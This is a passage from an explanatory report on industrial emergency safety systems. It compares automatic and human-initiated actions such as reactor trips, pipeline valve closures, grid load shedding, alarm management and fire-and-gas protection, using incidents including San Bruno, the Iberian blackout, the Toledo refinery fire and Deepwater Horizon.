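The office computer could trip a reactor, though nobody had given it that authority, because its data reached equipment whose readings the safety system relied on. Under the NRC guidance, reviewers should confirm that a software malfunction in a connected non-safety computer cannot affect the safety system's functions. Most importantly, the protection at Hatch could still shut the reactor down in a real emergency. The incident led to two days of lost generation and an unplanned stop and restart.

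### Who closes the valve on a burst gas pipeline

Long gas pipelines have valves every few miles so that crews can isolate a section. Workers have to travel to a manual valve to close it. An operator can close a remote-control valve from the control room. An automatic shutoff valve closes by itself when it senses signs of a rupture, such as a rapid fall in pressure.

On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) burst under a residential street in San Bruno, California. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2011 report that PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the gas. The valves nearest the break were manual, and employees had to drive to them through traffic. Control room staff saw the pressure fall within minutes but were slow to work out what had happened and where.

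The NTSB concluded that automatic or remote-control valves would have shortened the fire and reduced the damage. It recommended that the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), require one or the other in populated areas.

Pipeline companies had long resisted such a requirement, mainly because of the risk of false closures. A burst pipe lowers the pressure, but so can heavy demand on a cold morning. If a valve closes when there is no burst, every customer who depends on that line loses gas. Restoring gas is slow because workers must make sure that appliances are off before the gas returns and then relight pilot lights, often by visiting each building. A false closure in January could leave thousands of homes without heating for days.

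A second objection was that valves act too late to save many lives. In a 2006 memorandum that the NTSB criticised, a PG&E engineer argued that faster valves would do little for safety because most of the damage from a rupture happens in the first 30 seconds. That is a fair point about the initial explosion, but it does not account for a fire that burned for an hour and a half while firefighters could not get close. A 2012 study for PHMSA by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, found that closing valves quickly could substantially reduce fire damage to buildings if firefighters arrived early enough to make use of it.

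PHMSA's April 2022 valve rule covers most new onshore transmission pipelines at least six inches in diameter, and existing ones where a company replaces two or more miles of pipe within a five-mile stretch over two years. These pipelines need automatic or remote-controlled "rupture-mitigation valves", or an equivalent technology. The company must close the valves as soon as practicable, and no more than 30 minutes after it identifies a rupture.

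The rule sets a time limit but lets either a person or a machine close the valve. The 30 minutes start only when the company has identified the rupture, which was one of the slow steps at San Bruno. Companies must have procedures for identifying ruptures. For example, they must treat an unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes as notice of a potential rupture and investigate it. Even with these procedures, a remote-control valve stays open until a person is convinced that there is a rupture.

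The rule does not require companies to fit these valves on existing pipelines unless they are replacing them, so it falls short of what the NTSB wanted. For older pipelines in populated areas, the company still assesses whether a faster valve is worthwhile. In May 2023 a federal appeals court struck down the rule for gathering lines, which carry gas from wells, because PHMSA had not properly justified the costs of including them. A National Academies committee that studied existing transmission pipelines for PHMSA did not recommend requiring the valves on all of them in its 2024 report.

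### Automatic load shedding

At every moment, a power grid has to generate as much electricity as its customers use. In Europe, the generators turn in step to produce current that alternates 50 times a second, or at 50 hertz (Hz). If a large power station fails, the remaining generators supply the shortfall from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortfall worse.

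The initial speed of the fall depends on the size of the shortfall and on the grid's inertia, H. This is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply the whole demand. Suppose H is 4 seconds and the grid suddenly loses 10% of its supply:

rate of fall = 50 × 0.10 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz per second

Without any response from other power stations, the frequency would fall to 49 Hz in 1.6 seconds. Control room operators could not choose which customers to disconnect in that time.

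Relays in substations disconnect demand instead. Each measures the frequency and opens a circuit breaker when it falls to a preset threshold. European Union rules for the continental grid require relays to disconnect about 5% of demand at 49.0 Hz and more in steps, up to a total of about 45% at 48.0 Hz. A relay has to act within 150 milliseconds. In the example, disconnecting 10% of demand would stop the fall in frequency. Planners decide in advance which districts lose power first, and customers get no warning.

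Human operators sometimes order load shedding themselves. In February 2021, extreme cold shut down many power stations in Texas, where the grid runs at 60 Hz. Early on 15 February, the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. According to the federal inquiry into the outages, many generators could have tripped if it had stayed there for nine minutes. The automatic relays were set to act at 59.3 Hz, just below the lowest frequency reached. Operators stopped the decline by ordering local utilities to cut off customers, and they could make that decision because the problem developed over minutes.

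### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, load shedding worked in Spain and Portugal, but the grid collapsed anyway. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up the official investigation panel, which had 49 members and was chaired by experts from two unaffected grid operators (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*). The times below come from the panel's media briefing (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026), except the last, which comes from the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, or REE (2025).

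| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts (MW) disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula drops out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish system collapses |

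The original problem was high voltage, not low frequency. Many generators help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When rising voltage caused some generators to disconnect, the grid could absorb less reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

Load shedding began after the loss of generation lowered the grid's frequency. According to REE, relays first disconnected pumps that store energy by moving water uphill, about 2,000 MW at 49.5 Hz and another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz. They then disconnected customers at 49 Hz. Disconnecting the pumps first makes sense because few people notice when they stop.

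The panel found that load shedding could not stop the blackout because overvoltage caused it. Load shedding may even have made the overvoltage worse, since disconnecting customers leaves the power lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage. REE lists this effect among the circumstances of the collapse, and the Spanish government's inquiry also thought it possible, according to the trade publication Enlit. It is less clear how much difference it made, as REE also describes the system as "already condemned" by then because it had lost so much generation.

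REE has an interest in the answer, since the government's inquiry assigned it a large share of the responsibility. In its own report, REE stresses failures by the power companies, arguing that several generators disconnected improperly while transmission grid voltage was still within legal limits. The panel, which assigned no blame, supports part of this argument. It found that many protection settings either departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. But ENTSO-E also points to Spain's unusually high voltage limit, 435 kilovolts compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room between normal operation and the level at which generators disconnect.

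Those disconnections were also emergency actions. Each generator's relay was installed to protect its owner's equipment and operated independently of the others. Together, the disconnections removed generation and voltage control that the whole grid needed.

Connecting more of Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but they required manual switching. Operators had disconnected some of them earlier, when the voltage was low, and only about 58% of the capacity was connected at 12:32. They had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended updating the automatic defence plans to deal with fast changes in voltage.

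Load shedding can also fail to stop a fall in frequency, the problem it was designed for. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), line failures that day cut off part of the Czech grid from its neighbours. Generation and demand in the isolated area were so mismatched that automatic load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area collapsed immediately.

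### Does time, cost or reversibility explain who decides?

Who gets to start an emergency action could plausibly depend on how long people have to respond, how much harm the action does if started by mistake, and how easily someone can undo it.

| Action | Time to respond | Cost of a false action | Reversal | Who starts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor trip | Often seconds | Lost generation, two days at Hatch | Hours or days | Automatic system or operator |
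| Emergency injection | Minutes at Three Mile Island | Risk of overfilling the cooling system | Operator can stop the pumps | Automatic system or operator |
| Load shedding, sudden loss of supply | Seconds | Some customers lose power | Minutes to hours | Automatic relays |
| Load shedding, growing shortage | Minutes or longer | Some customers lose power | Minutes to hours | Grid operator |
| Closing a gas pipeline | Fire may start at once and burns until the gas stops | Customers lose gas, perhaps in winter | Possibly days | Person or automatic valve, as the company chooses |

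The time available best explains whether a machine or a person decides. The two kinds of load shedding have similar consequences and are equally easy to reverse, but the decision is automated when it must be made in seconds and left to people when they have minutes. Spain's shunt reactors also fit this pattern, though with worse results. Operators switched them manually, which was fast enough for the slow voltage changes of an ordinary day but far too slow for the changes that occurred.

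Cost and reversibility are weaker explanations for which actions are automatic. They seem to explain the pipelines, where companies keep people involved because a false closure is expensive and slow to undo. But a false reactor trip is also expensive and slow to undo, and reactor trips are automatic everywhere in the United States. This is probably because, as with the pressure vessel, a missed trip could be far worse than a false one, so the list should also include the harm from not acting.

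Whether a system can act without human confirmation also depends on the quality of its signal. IEEE 603 calls for safety systems to measure the relevant variable directly where feasible, and the NRC guidance gives the example of flow sensors that detect a loss of flow. Grid frequency directly reflects the balance between supply and demand, so a relay can act on it with little risk of misidentifying a shortage. Pressure in a gas pipeline is more ambiguous, which gives pipeline companies a reason to want a person to check. People can misread an indirect signal too, as the operators at Three Mile Island did when they relied on the pressurizer level. In Spain, the relays measured the frequency correctly, but the frequency did not show that the voltage was too high.

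Two otherwise identical gas pipelines in the same town can have different valves, depending on when the company laid them. A new pipeline has to meet the 2022 rule, while an old one can keep its manual valves if the company's own assessment supports them, even though a fire would be just as dangerous to the neighbours.

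## Alarms that depend on an operator

When a person starts an emergency action, they are usually responding to an alarm. The controller sounds the alarm without human confirmation, but unlike a trip, the alarm changes nothing in the plant. If the pressure vessel's horn sounds at 13 bar and nobody reacts, the pressure keeps rising until the trip at 15 bar.

Engineers reserve the word "alarm" for signals that need a response. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) advises against presenting normal events such as "pump stopped" as alarms. The next section covers evacuation alarms, which tell people to leave rather than to operate anything.

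### From the horn to the valve

An operator has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it. If a leaking valve raises the vessel's pressure by 0.1 bar a minute, the pressure takes 20 minutes to climb from the alarm at 13 bar to the trip at 15 bar. The times below are invented, but the problems are common.

| Step | At the vessel | Time | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
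| Notice | The operator hears the horn and reads the message | 1 minute | Other alarms push the message off the screen |
| Diagnose | The operator compares the pressure with the feed flow | 5 minutes | A faulty reading points to the wrong cause |
| Decide | The operator chooses to stop the feed | 2 minutes | No written response exists, or stopping looks too costly |
| Act | The operator closes a valve from the control room, or sends a colleague to close one by hand | 1 minute, or 10 by hand | Someone closes the wrong valve |

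The response takes 9 minutes from the control room and 18 by hand, and doing it by hand leaves only two minutes for the pressure to stop rising. In the earlier example of a faster failure, where the pressure rises 5 bar a minute, an alarm offers no protection because the operator has only 24 seconds between the alarm and the trip.

Under the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the process safety time runs from the original failure to the hazardous event, so it also starts before the alarm sounds. In the fast case it is two minutes, and the first 36 seconds pass before the pressure reaches the alarm setting of 13 bar. Lowering the alarm to 11 bar would give the operator more time, but ordinary pressure swings would then set it off, and operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

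In *Why is alarm management an issue?*, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists among its basic principles that every alarm should have a defined response and that its setting should leave enough time to carry that response out. Control room design also matters, because an operator under stress may shut down the wrong unit if the shutdown switches for different units look alike and sit together, according to Bureau of Indian Standards guidance.

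### How much protection an operator can count for

A company can normally claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by a factor of ten at most, which means assuming a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 or worse. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, if the company claims a larger reduction, the alarm and the operator together count as a safety system, and the company has to meet IEC 61511 for the whole arrangement.

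One reason for the limit is that most alarms come from the control system, which is subject to the same limit. Another is that several things have to work in turn. Suppose the sensor and horn fail 3% of the time, the operator 5% and the valve 2%:

chance that the response works = 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

The response to an alarm fails about one time in ten, although the operator fails only one time in 20, because the equipment can also fail. Even with a perfect operator, the same equipment could not reduce risk by a factor of 100.

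A factor of ten is still valuable. The vessel's trip needed a PFD of 0.002, which put it at SIL 2. If the company also claims a factor of ten for the alarm, the trip needs only:

0.000002 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.02

The risk reduction required of the trip falls in the SIL 1 range, so the company can buy a cheaper trip with less backup equipment. But if operators never respond to the alarm, the vessel will burst ten times as often as the company allows.

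To count as protection, an alarm must also be independent of the failure it guards against, so an alarm from the failed feed controller doesn't count. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance gives the example of a pressure control loop, which can count as protection against a failed flow control loop only if it has its own sensor, controller and valve. Similarly, a second alarm adds little protection if it goes to the same busy operator.

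### When the alarm reports a fault in the safety system

Some alarms warn that the protection itself has failed. Suppose an automatic test tries to move the vessel's only shutdown valve slightly and finds it stuck open. The logic solver can no longer stop the feed, so the plant specifies that an operator must stop the feed pump when an alarm reports the fault.

If an operator must respond to an alarm about a failed valve to keep the process safe, clause 11.3 of the 2003 edition in the Bureau of Indian Standards text makes the alarm part of the safety system and requires it to be independent of the control system. Otherwise, one control system failure could both drive the pressure up and hide the warning that the valve would not stop it. If the operator only has to call a technician to repair the valve, the alarm may come from the control system, but the company must still test it periodically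 and control changes to it as it does for the safety system.

The accompanying guidance similarly treats everything an operator needs in order to act, including the shutdown switch, as part of any safety function that includes the operator's action. Clause 11.2.6 also requires designers to take account of what people can and cannot do.

### Rules for managing alarms

Plants accumulate thousands of alarms because adding one to a modern control system takes only a few keystrokes, whereas adding one to a relay panel meant fitting a lamp and running a wire. The main guides to managing alarms are EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association in Britain, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation in the United States. The international standard IEC 62682 is based on ISA-18.2.

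EEMUA 191's target is for each operator to receive no more than one alarm every ten minutes on average in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1% of the time.

Operators use priorities to decide which alarm to deal with first. An alarm's priority normally depends on how bad the consequences would be and how soon they would occur. A common target is for about 5% of alarms to have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, because a high priority doesn't help the operator choose between alarms if most of them have it.

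Engineers can also reduce repeated alarms. A deadband keeps the vessel's 13-bar alarm from clearing until the pressure has dropped to, say, 12.5 bar, so the horn sounds once instead of repeatedly when the pressure hovers around 13. A short delay has a similar effect. Other methods hide alarms that are no longer useful, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that is already off. The Norwegian offshore guidance *Principles for alarm systems design* recommends a separate set of "key alarms", including every important safety alarm, that operators can still use in an overload.

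Hiding an alarm keeps the operator from responding to it, much as a bypass prevents a trip, so the standards set different authorisation rules for each way of doing it. An operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time. Program logic can suppress an alarm under conditions that engineers approved in advance. Taking an alarm out of service for maintenance requires separate authorisation. Permanent changes to a setting or priority go through the company's change-control procedure. For alarms that protect against major accidents, HSE expects additional documentation, training and testing.

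### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. Staff spent about five hours trying to steady the plant under what HSE calls a barrage of alarms. At about 1:23 p.m. some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

HSE's 1997 investigation report traced the release to a valve on the outlet of one vessel. The valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and could leave only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare. The liquid overfilled a drum on the flare line, and a corroded outlet pipe broke.

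In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The refinery had given high priority to 87% of its 2,040 alarms, so the colours and tones could not help them choose which to deal with first. Their screens also lacked an overview of the process that would have shown more liquid entering the vessel than leaving it. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators had the authority to stop it, but they were still treating the upset as controllable.

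### Toledo, 2022

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found a similar sequence at a refinery in Ohio. The times here come from the CSB's 2024 report, *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery*.

On 20 September 2022, a leak and an emergency shutdown in one refinery unit disrupted others. From about 7 a.m., alarms flooded the main control console almost continuously. Late that afternoon, a drum of naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to petrol, began to overfill. At 5:41 p.m., an operator opened a valve to send the naphtha to another unit. The naphtha filled a tower there and overflowed through a bypass pipe into the fuel gas mix drum, which was supposed to supply gas to the refinery's furnaces.

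The alarm for high level in the mix drum sounded at 6:10 p.m. It had high priority and its own colour. The operators' console received 55 alarms in the next seven minutes, and an operator did not radio colleagues outside to check the drum until 6:17. Those colleagues began draining it by hand, a job they did often. This time the drum held naphtha, and some of it reached the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46 p.m., killing two of the workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey.

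The console recorded 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., an average of one every 12 seconds. The table compares the worst periods at both refineries with the benchmarks.

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes |
| --- | --- |
| EEMUA 191 target, steady operation | 1 |
| Flood threshold | More than 10 |
| EEMUA 191, "hard to cope with" | 20 to 100 |
| EEMUA 191, "definitely excessive" | More than 100 |
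| Toledo, last two hours before the fire | 24 to 281 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | About 250 |

Six repeating alarms produced almost half of the 765 that sounded at Toledo between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. The most frequent one signaled high flow from the other unit into the mix drum and was the best available clue to where the liquid was coming from. It sounded 22 times in one minute. CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the naphtha valve stayed open until 7:04 p.m. An operator had also shelved the two high-level alarms on the overflowing tower, which the refinery's rules allowed for up to 12 hours.

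The delay in noticing was only part of the failure. The refinery had no written procedure for a high level in the mix drum, so operators habitually called someone to drain it. The useful response was to find the source and close the valve. Even if the operators had noticed sooner, they might still have sent people to drain naphtha.

The refinery had met the ISA-18.2 targets in most months of 2022. The target of limiting alarm floods to 1% of the time allows about seven hours of flood a month, and all seven could fall on one shift. CSB recommended that ISA add limits for individual floods. According to a later CSB summary, the refinery's new owner has begun to review floods daily as well as monthly, and to track every console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

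### What simulator studies have measured

The factor of ten is mostly a convention. Real emergencies are too rare and too varied to yield a failure rate, so researchers study operators in simulators. One of the best-documented experiments took place at Norway's Halden research centre as part of the International HRA Empirical Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in stages from 2009.

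In an exercise, 14 crews of licensed reactor operators had to identify and isolate a steam generator with a burst tube. One crew missed the 20-minute limit in the simple version. In the harder version, a steam pipe also broke, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a burst tube were missing. Seven of the 14 crews missed the 25-minute limit for that version.

One failure in 14 is about 7%, which looks consistent with the usual assumption. But with so few crews, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 34%. The crews also knew they were in a simulator and that something was about to happen, and they worked as teams with detailed procedures. A lone refinery operator at the end of a night shift might do worse. Comparing the two versions is more informative than either number, because the same crews did much worse when the evidence was misleading.

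Companies that need to estimate how likely an operator is to fail at a particular task often use handbooks. The best known, by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann (1983), puts the chance of failing to respond to a single alarm at about 1 in 10,000. If more than 40 alarms sound together, the chance of failing to respond to any particular one rises to 1 in 4. These figures are for nuclear control rooms and rest largely on Swain and Guttmann's judgement. If the second figure is roughly right, though, crediting an operator's response with a tenfold reduction in risk is too generous when many alarms sound at once.

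The plant upset that makes an alarm necessary often sets off many other alarms at the same time, which makes the important one easy for the operator to miss. The layer-by-layer calculation ignores this link, because it multiplies the alarm's failure rate by those of the other layers as if operator errors were independent of plant upsets.

### Replacing the operator with a trip

The obvious remedy is to have the logic solver trip the process automatically. A trip does not require anyone to notice the alarm or diagnose the problem, and its response time is more consistent than an operator's. Engineers can also test it and estimate its failure rate more confidently than a person's. After Toledo, CSB recommended engineered safeguards against overfilling that do not rely solely on human intervention.

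Toledo's designers had considered an automatic link that would have closed the naphtha valve when the level in the tower rose too high. A team reviewing the design in 2016 apparently deleted it, after a project document had called it "good design" but unnecessary because a relief valve already protected the tower from bursting. Nobody had considered that the tower might overflow into the fuel system instead.

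Defenders of the operator's role reply that people can recognise a faulty sensor and deal with situations that no designer foresaw. In November 2019, for example, naphtha took the same route into the refinery's mix drum after a loss of steam, and operators worked out what was happening and closed the valve before the liquid reached the furnaces. Closing a valve automatically can also move a problem elsewhere. In 2022 the operator opened the valve because another drum was overfilling, and an automatic closure would have left that drum with nowhere to send its naphtha.

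The reply is a good reason to keep people informed, but a weaker reason to make the plant depend on them. The refinery relied on the same kind of improvisation in 2019 and 2022, and it worked only once. The automatic link would have stopped the flow both times, even though it was designed for a different hazard. Operators would still have had to attend to the other drum, perhaps by shutting down the unit feeding it, but they would have had one overflow to handle instead of two.

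A plant can use both an alarm and an automatic trip. For example, with an alarm at 13 bar and a trip at 15 bar, an operator who has time can find a less disruptive solution than a full shutdown, and the trip shuts the plant down if the operator doesn't respond. An alarm alone is easier to justify where the danger develops slowly and a false trip would do serious harm, or where the right action depends on circumstances that sensors can't measure. Even then, the company needs to show that the operator will have enough time to respond and a written procedure to follow.

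Since the fire, the Toledo refinery has limited flow through the naphtha valve to roughly a third of its maximum by restricting how far the valve can open. The mix drum now drains automatically to a safe vessel when liquid collects in it, though operators can still switch this off.

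## Evacuation alarms and fire protection

Closing the feed to a leaking vessel does nothing about the gas that has already escaped, so a fire and gas system detects leaks and fires, warns people, and starts equipment that limits the harm. Most of these actions are automatic, but the order to abandon a platform or evacuate a town usually comes from a person.

### Detecting gas and fire

Many gas detectors shine infrared light through the air and measure how much of the light the gas absorbs, according to Lundteigen's *Fire and Gas Detection Systems* (2026). Engineers set the detectors' alarms at a percentage of the lower explosive limit (LEL), the lowest concentration of gas in air that can ignite. If a gas has an LEL of 5%, an alarm set at 20% of the LEL sounds when the gas makes up 1% of the air.

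A point detector samples the air in a small chamber, so gas has to drift in to be detected. A line detector sends a beam through open air to a receiver and can cover several possible leaks. But it can't distinguish a small, dense cloud from a large, thin one, because one metre of gas at 50% of the LEL dims the beam as much as five metres at 10%. Acoustic detectors pick up the ultrasound from gas escaping under pressure.

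Fire detectors react to flames, smoke or heat. Ultraviolet flame detectors respond in under 25 milliseconds, but welding or lightning can set them off. Infrared flame detectors are not sensitive to welding but take three to five seconds to respond. Steam from a shower can trigger some smoke detectors.

A pressure transmitter is always in contact with the pressure it measures, but a working gas detector can miss a leak if the wind carries the gas away from it. Acoustic detectors avoid this problem, but they miss slow, quiet leaks. One commercial model uses a neural network to distinguish the sound of a leak from background noise, so AI is already used in sensing, though not in the rule that determines what to shut down.

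### From one alarm to a confirmed detection

NORSOK S-001, the Norwegian offshore industry's standard for technical safety, sets two gas alarm levels. For a point detector among process equipment, Lundteigen gives the examples of 20% of the lower explosive limit (LEL) for the low alarm and 30% for the high alarm, which counts as confirmed detection. After a low alarm, someone inspects the area. Once gas is confirmed, the system shuts down the plant automatically. In a fast leak, the high alarm may follow the low one almost immediately.

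The standard also uses voting to guard against false alarms. Where there are at least three gas, smoke or flame detectors, two must normally detect a hazard before the system acts. One heat detector is enough, but releasing water over an area because of gas requires six gas detectors to detect it.

Voting is more likely to delay the response to a gas leak than to high pressure in the pressure vessel. High pressure should raise the readings of all three transmitters, but a small gas cloud may reach only one detector. If the rule requires two, the system does not act until the gas reaches a second detector.

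| Signal | Typical response | Who or what starts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gas detector at the low level | Control room alarm, then an inspection | Automatic alarm, human inspection |
| Confirmed gas in the process area | Isolation valves close, possible ignition sources lose power, fire pumps start | Automatic |
| Confirmed smoke or fire in a building | Fans stop and dampers close | Automatic |
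| Confirmed fire in the process area | Shutdown, water spray and, if needed, depressurization | Automatic, with manual controls |
| Danger to everyone on site | General alarm, then evacuation alarm | Varies for the general alarm; usually a person for evacuation |

Isolation valves divide the plant into sections so that a fire can burn only one section's contents. Depressurization then sends that section's gas to the flare before the heat can burst the equipment. Since the shutdown cuts the main power, the fire and gas system needs its own battery-backed supply.

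In Norway, *§ 32 Fire and gas detection system*, a regulation from the offshore safety regulator Havtil, requires automatic actions to limit the consequences when the system detects fire or gas. It refers companies to NORSOK S-001 and ISO 13702, the international standard on controlling offshore fires and explosions, for the design. Drilling rigs registered as ships may use a different standard. Lundteigen notes that not all countries treat fire and gas systems as safety instrumented systems, although many manufacturers certify the equipment to IEC 61508.

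### Who tells people to leave

When a general alarm sounds, people go to their muster stations to be counted, and when an evacuation alarm sounds, they leave the site. Havtil's guidelines recommend that staff be able to trigger both alarms from the central control room and the bridge, and the evacuation alarm from the radio room as well.

There are good reasons to let a person decide whether to evacuate. Launching a lifeboat at night is dangerous and hard to reverse, so a false evacuation could kill someone, while a false general alarm only interrupts the crew's sleep. The best way out also depends on where the smoke is going and which boats people can reach.

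Warning a town usually involves a second organisation. A US nuclear plant, for example, must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. Plant staff recommend what to do, but those authorities decide whether to evacuate the public.

### Fire-fighting gas that can kill

Some systems put out fires by flooding a room with gas. Carbon dioxide works mainly by displacing oxygen, and the usual dose is at least a third of the air in the room. Lundteigen puts the level that immediately endangers life at 4%, so a false release can kill people in the room.

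The main safeguard for fire-extinguishing systems that flood a whole room is a warning that gives people time to leave. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires an alarm before the discharge that people can notice above the surrounding noise and light, early enough for them to leave safely. On ships, the International Code for Fire Safety Systems requires the warning to last as long as people need to leave, and at least 20 seconds. It also requires a person to trigger the release unless the ship's flag state permits automatic release.

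Some systems also have an abort switch. NFPA 2001, a US standard for gases that are less dangerous to breathe than carbon dioxide, requires any such switch to work only while someone holds it down. This prevents anyone from leaving the protection switched off by accident, but the person holding the switch has to stay in the room.

Delay also gives a real fire time to grow. According to Havtil's guidelines, the requirement to fight fires quickly makes carbon dioxide difficult to use in rooms where people may be.

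### Why reliability targets are harder to set

The vessel's trip either prevents a burst or doesn't, so a single probability of failure on demand (PFD) describes it well. Fire protection can partly succeed, since water that arrives a minute late may save the next tank but not the people beside the leak.

It can also fail with all its equipment working. A 2018 technical report from the International Society of Automation therefore combines three measures for fire and gas systems, according to Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*: how much the detectors cover, how reliable the equipment is, and how effective the response is. Suppose the detectors would pick up 80% of leaks, the equipment works 99% of the time and the response is effective 90% of the time:

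chance of limiting the harm = 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 0.71

Equipment that fails a tenth as often would raise the result only to 0.72. The company would gain far more from better-placed detectors than from a higher safety integrity level (SIL).

Protective functions also often share equipment, which layer of protection analysis does not account for. Jahanian proposes a method that does, and applies it to a six-kilometre road tunnel with 0.7 fires a year. The tunnel has five responses to a fire: automatic and manual fire suppression, automatic and manual smoke extraction, and evacuation. They depend on ten subsystems, including the operator and the tunnel users, and four of the five responses share a single control system.

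Each of the ten subsystems either works or doesn't, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. For each combination, the method calculates which responses would succeed, how bad the outcome would be, and how often a fire would coincide with that combination. In this model, people die when the evacuation and both kinds of smoke extraction all fail.

If automatic smoke extraction has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, fatal fires occur 0.024 times a year, against a tolerable rate of 0.001. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the three responses gives only about 0.003, because it ignores their shared control system, whose failure disables all three and causes more than half of the fatal fires. Jahanian lowers the PFD until every type of outcome is tolerable, which happens at 0.004, in the range for safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

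This is a clear improvement on simple multiplication, but the target still depends on assumptions about people, such as that tunnel users fail to respond properly one time in five. It also needs a cut-off between success and failure. In Jahanian's example, a ventilation damper counts as working if 60% of its slats open, so one with 59% of its slats open counts the same as one that stays shut.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

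On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico onto the *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and operated. The gas exploded at about 9:50 p.m., killing 11 of the 126 people aboard, and the rig sank two days later. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes which emergency actions were automatic and which needed a person.

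| Action | Who or what was meant to start it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General alarm | A person at one of three control stations | Sounded only after the explosions |
| Engine shutdown on gas | A person on the bridge | Nobody ordered it |
| Engine shutdown on overspeed | Automatic, at 13%, 15% and 18% above normal speed | Witnesses heard the engines speed up; investigators could not establish why the trips did not prevent it |
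| Power cut to a drill-floor control panel if it lost the air pressure that kept gas out | Automatic | The crew had bypassed it, reportedly for five years |
| Start of reserve generators | Automatic | Main power never returned |
| Carbon dioxide release in the engine rooms | A person | Nobody released it |
| Disconnection from the well | A person | The signal never left the control panel |

A carbon dioxide system did discharge in the electronics technicians' room, probably because the explosion set it off.

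The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, also had an automatic function meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well if the preventer lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure from the rig. CSB concluded in 2014 that this function probably operated that night, but that the blades could not seal the well because the pipe had buckled.

The crew had set some detectors to "inhibited", so a detection appeared on the control panel but no alarm sounded. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, testified that managers "did not want people woke up at three o'clock in the morning" by false alarms (Claims Journal, 2010). He said the system had been like this for a year (PBS NewsHour, *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says*, 2010).

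Transocean denied that this was an oversight or a matter of convenience. In a statement reported by Fox News, it said that a person on the bridge sounds the general alarm when conditions require it, and that too many false alarms can be a safety risk. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, published by the maritime news site gCaptain, makes a similar point. It adds that detections from inhibited sensors, such as those in cabins where shower steam can look like smoke, still appear on the bridge.

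That argument is reasonable for a smoke detector next to a shower, but inhibiting detectors makes the whole crew's warning depend on someone on watch reacting to a panel. Transocean also said the alarms were all in good condition, but an audit seven months earlier had found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The US Coast Guard treated the inhibited detectors as part of a wider pattern of bypassed safety equipment.

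The inhibition probably didn't decide the outcome, because several gas alarms reached the bridge. The rig's procedures required the general alarm once two gas detectors had activated, but nobody sounded it in time.

Gas detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes also only raised an alarm. The officer on watch could have shut down the engines from the bridge but had no training or procedure for doing so. The US Coast Guard thought a prompt shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions around the engine rooms.

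Shutting down the engines automatically would also have been dangerous, because they powered the thrusters that held the rig above the well. If the rig had drifted, it could have damaged the pipe connecting it to the well. The 1989 international code for mobile rigs did not specify whether gas detection should stop equipment or only sound an alarm. The 2009 version suggests "special consideration" for rigs that use thrusters to hold position, but does not specify which shutdowns should be automatic.

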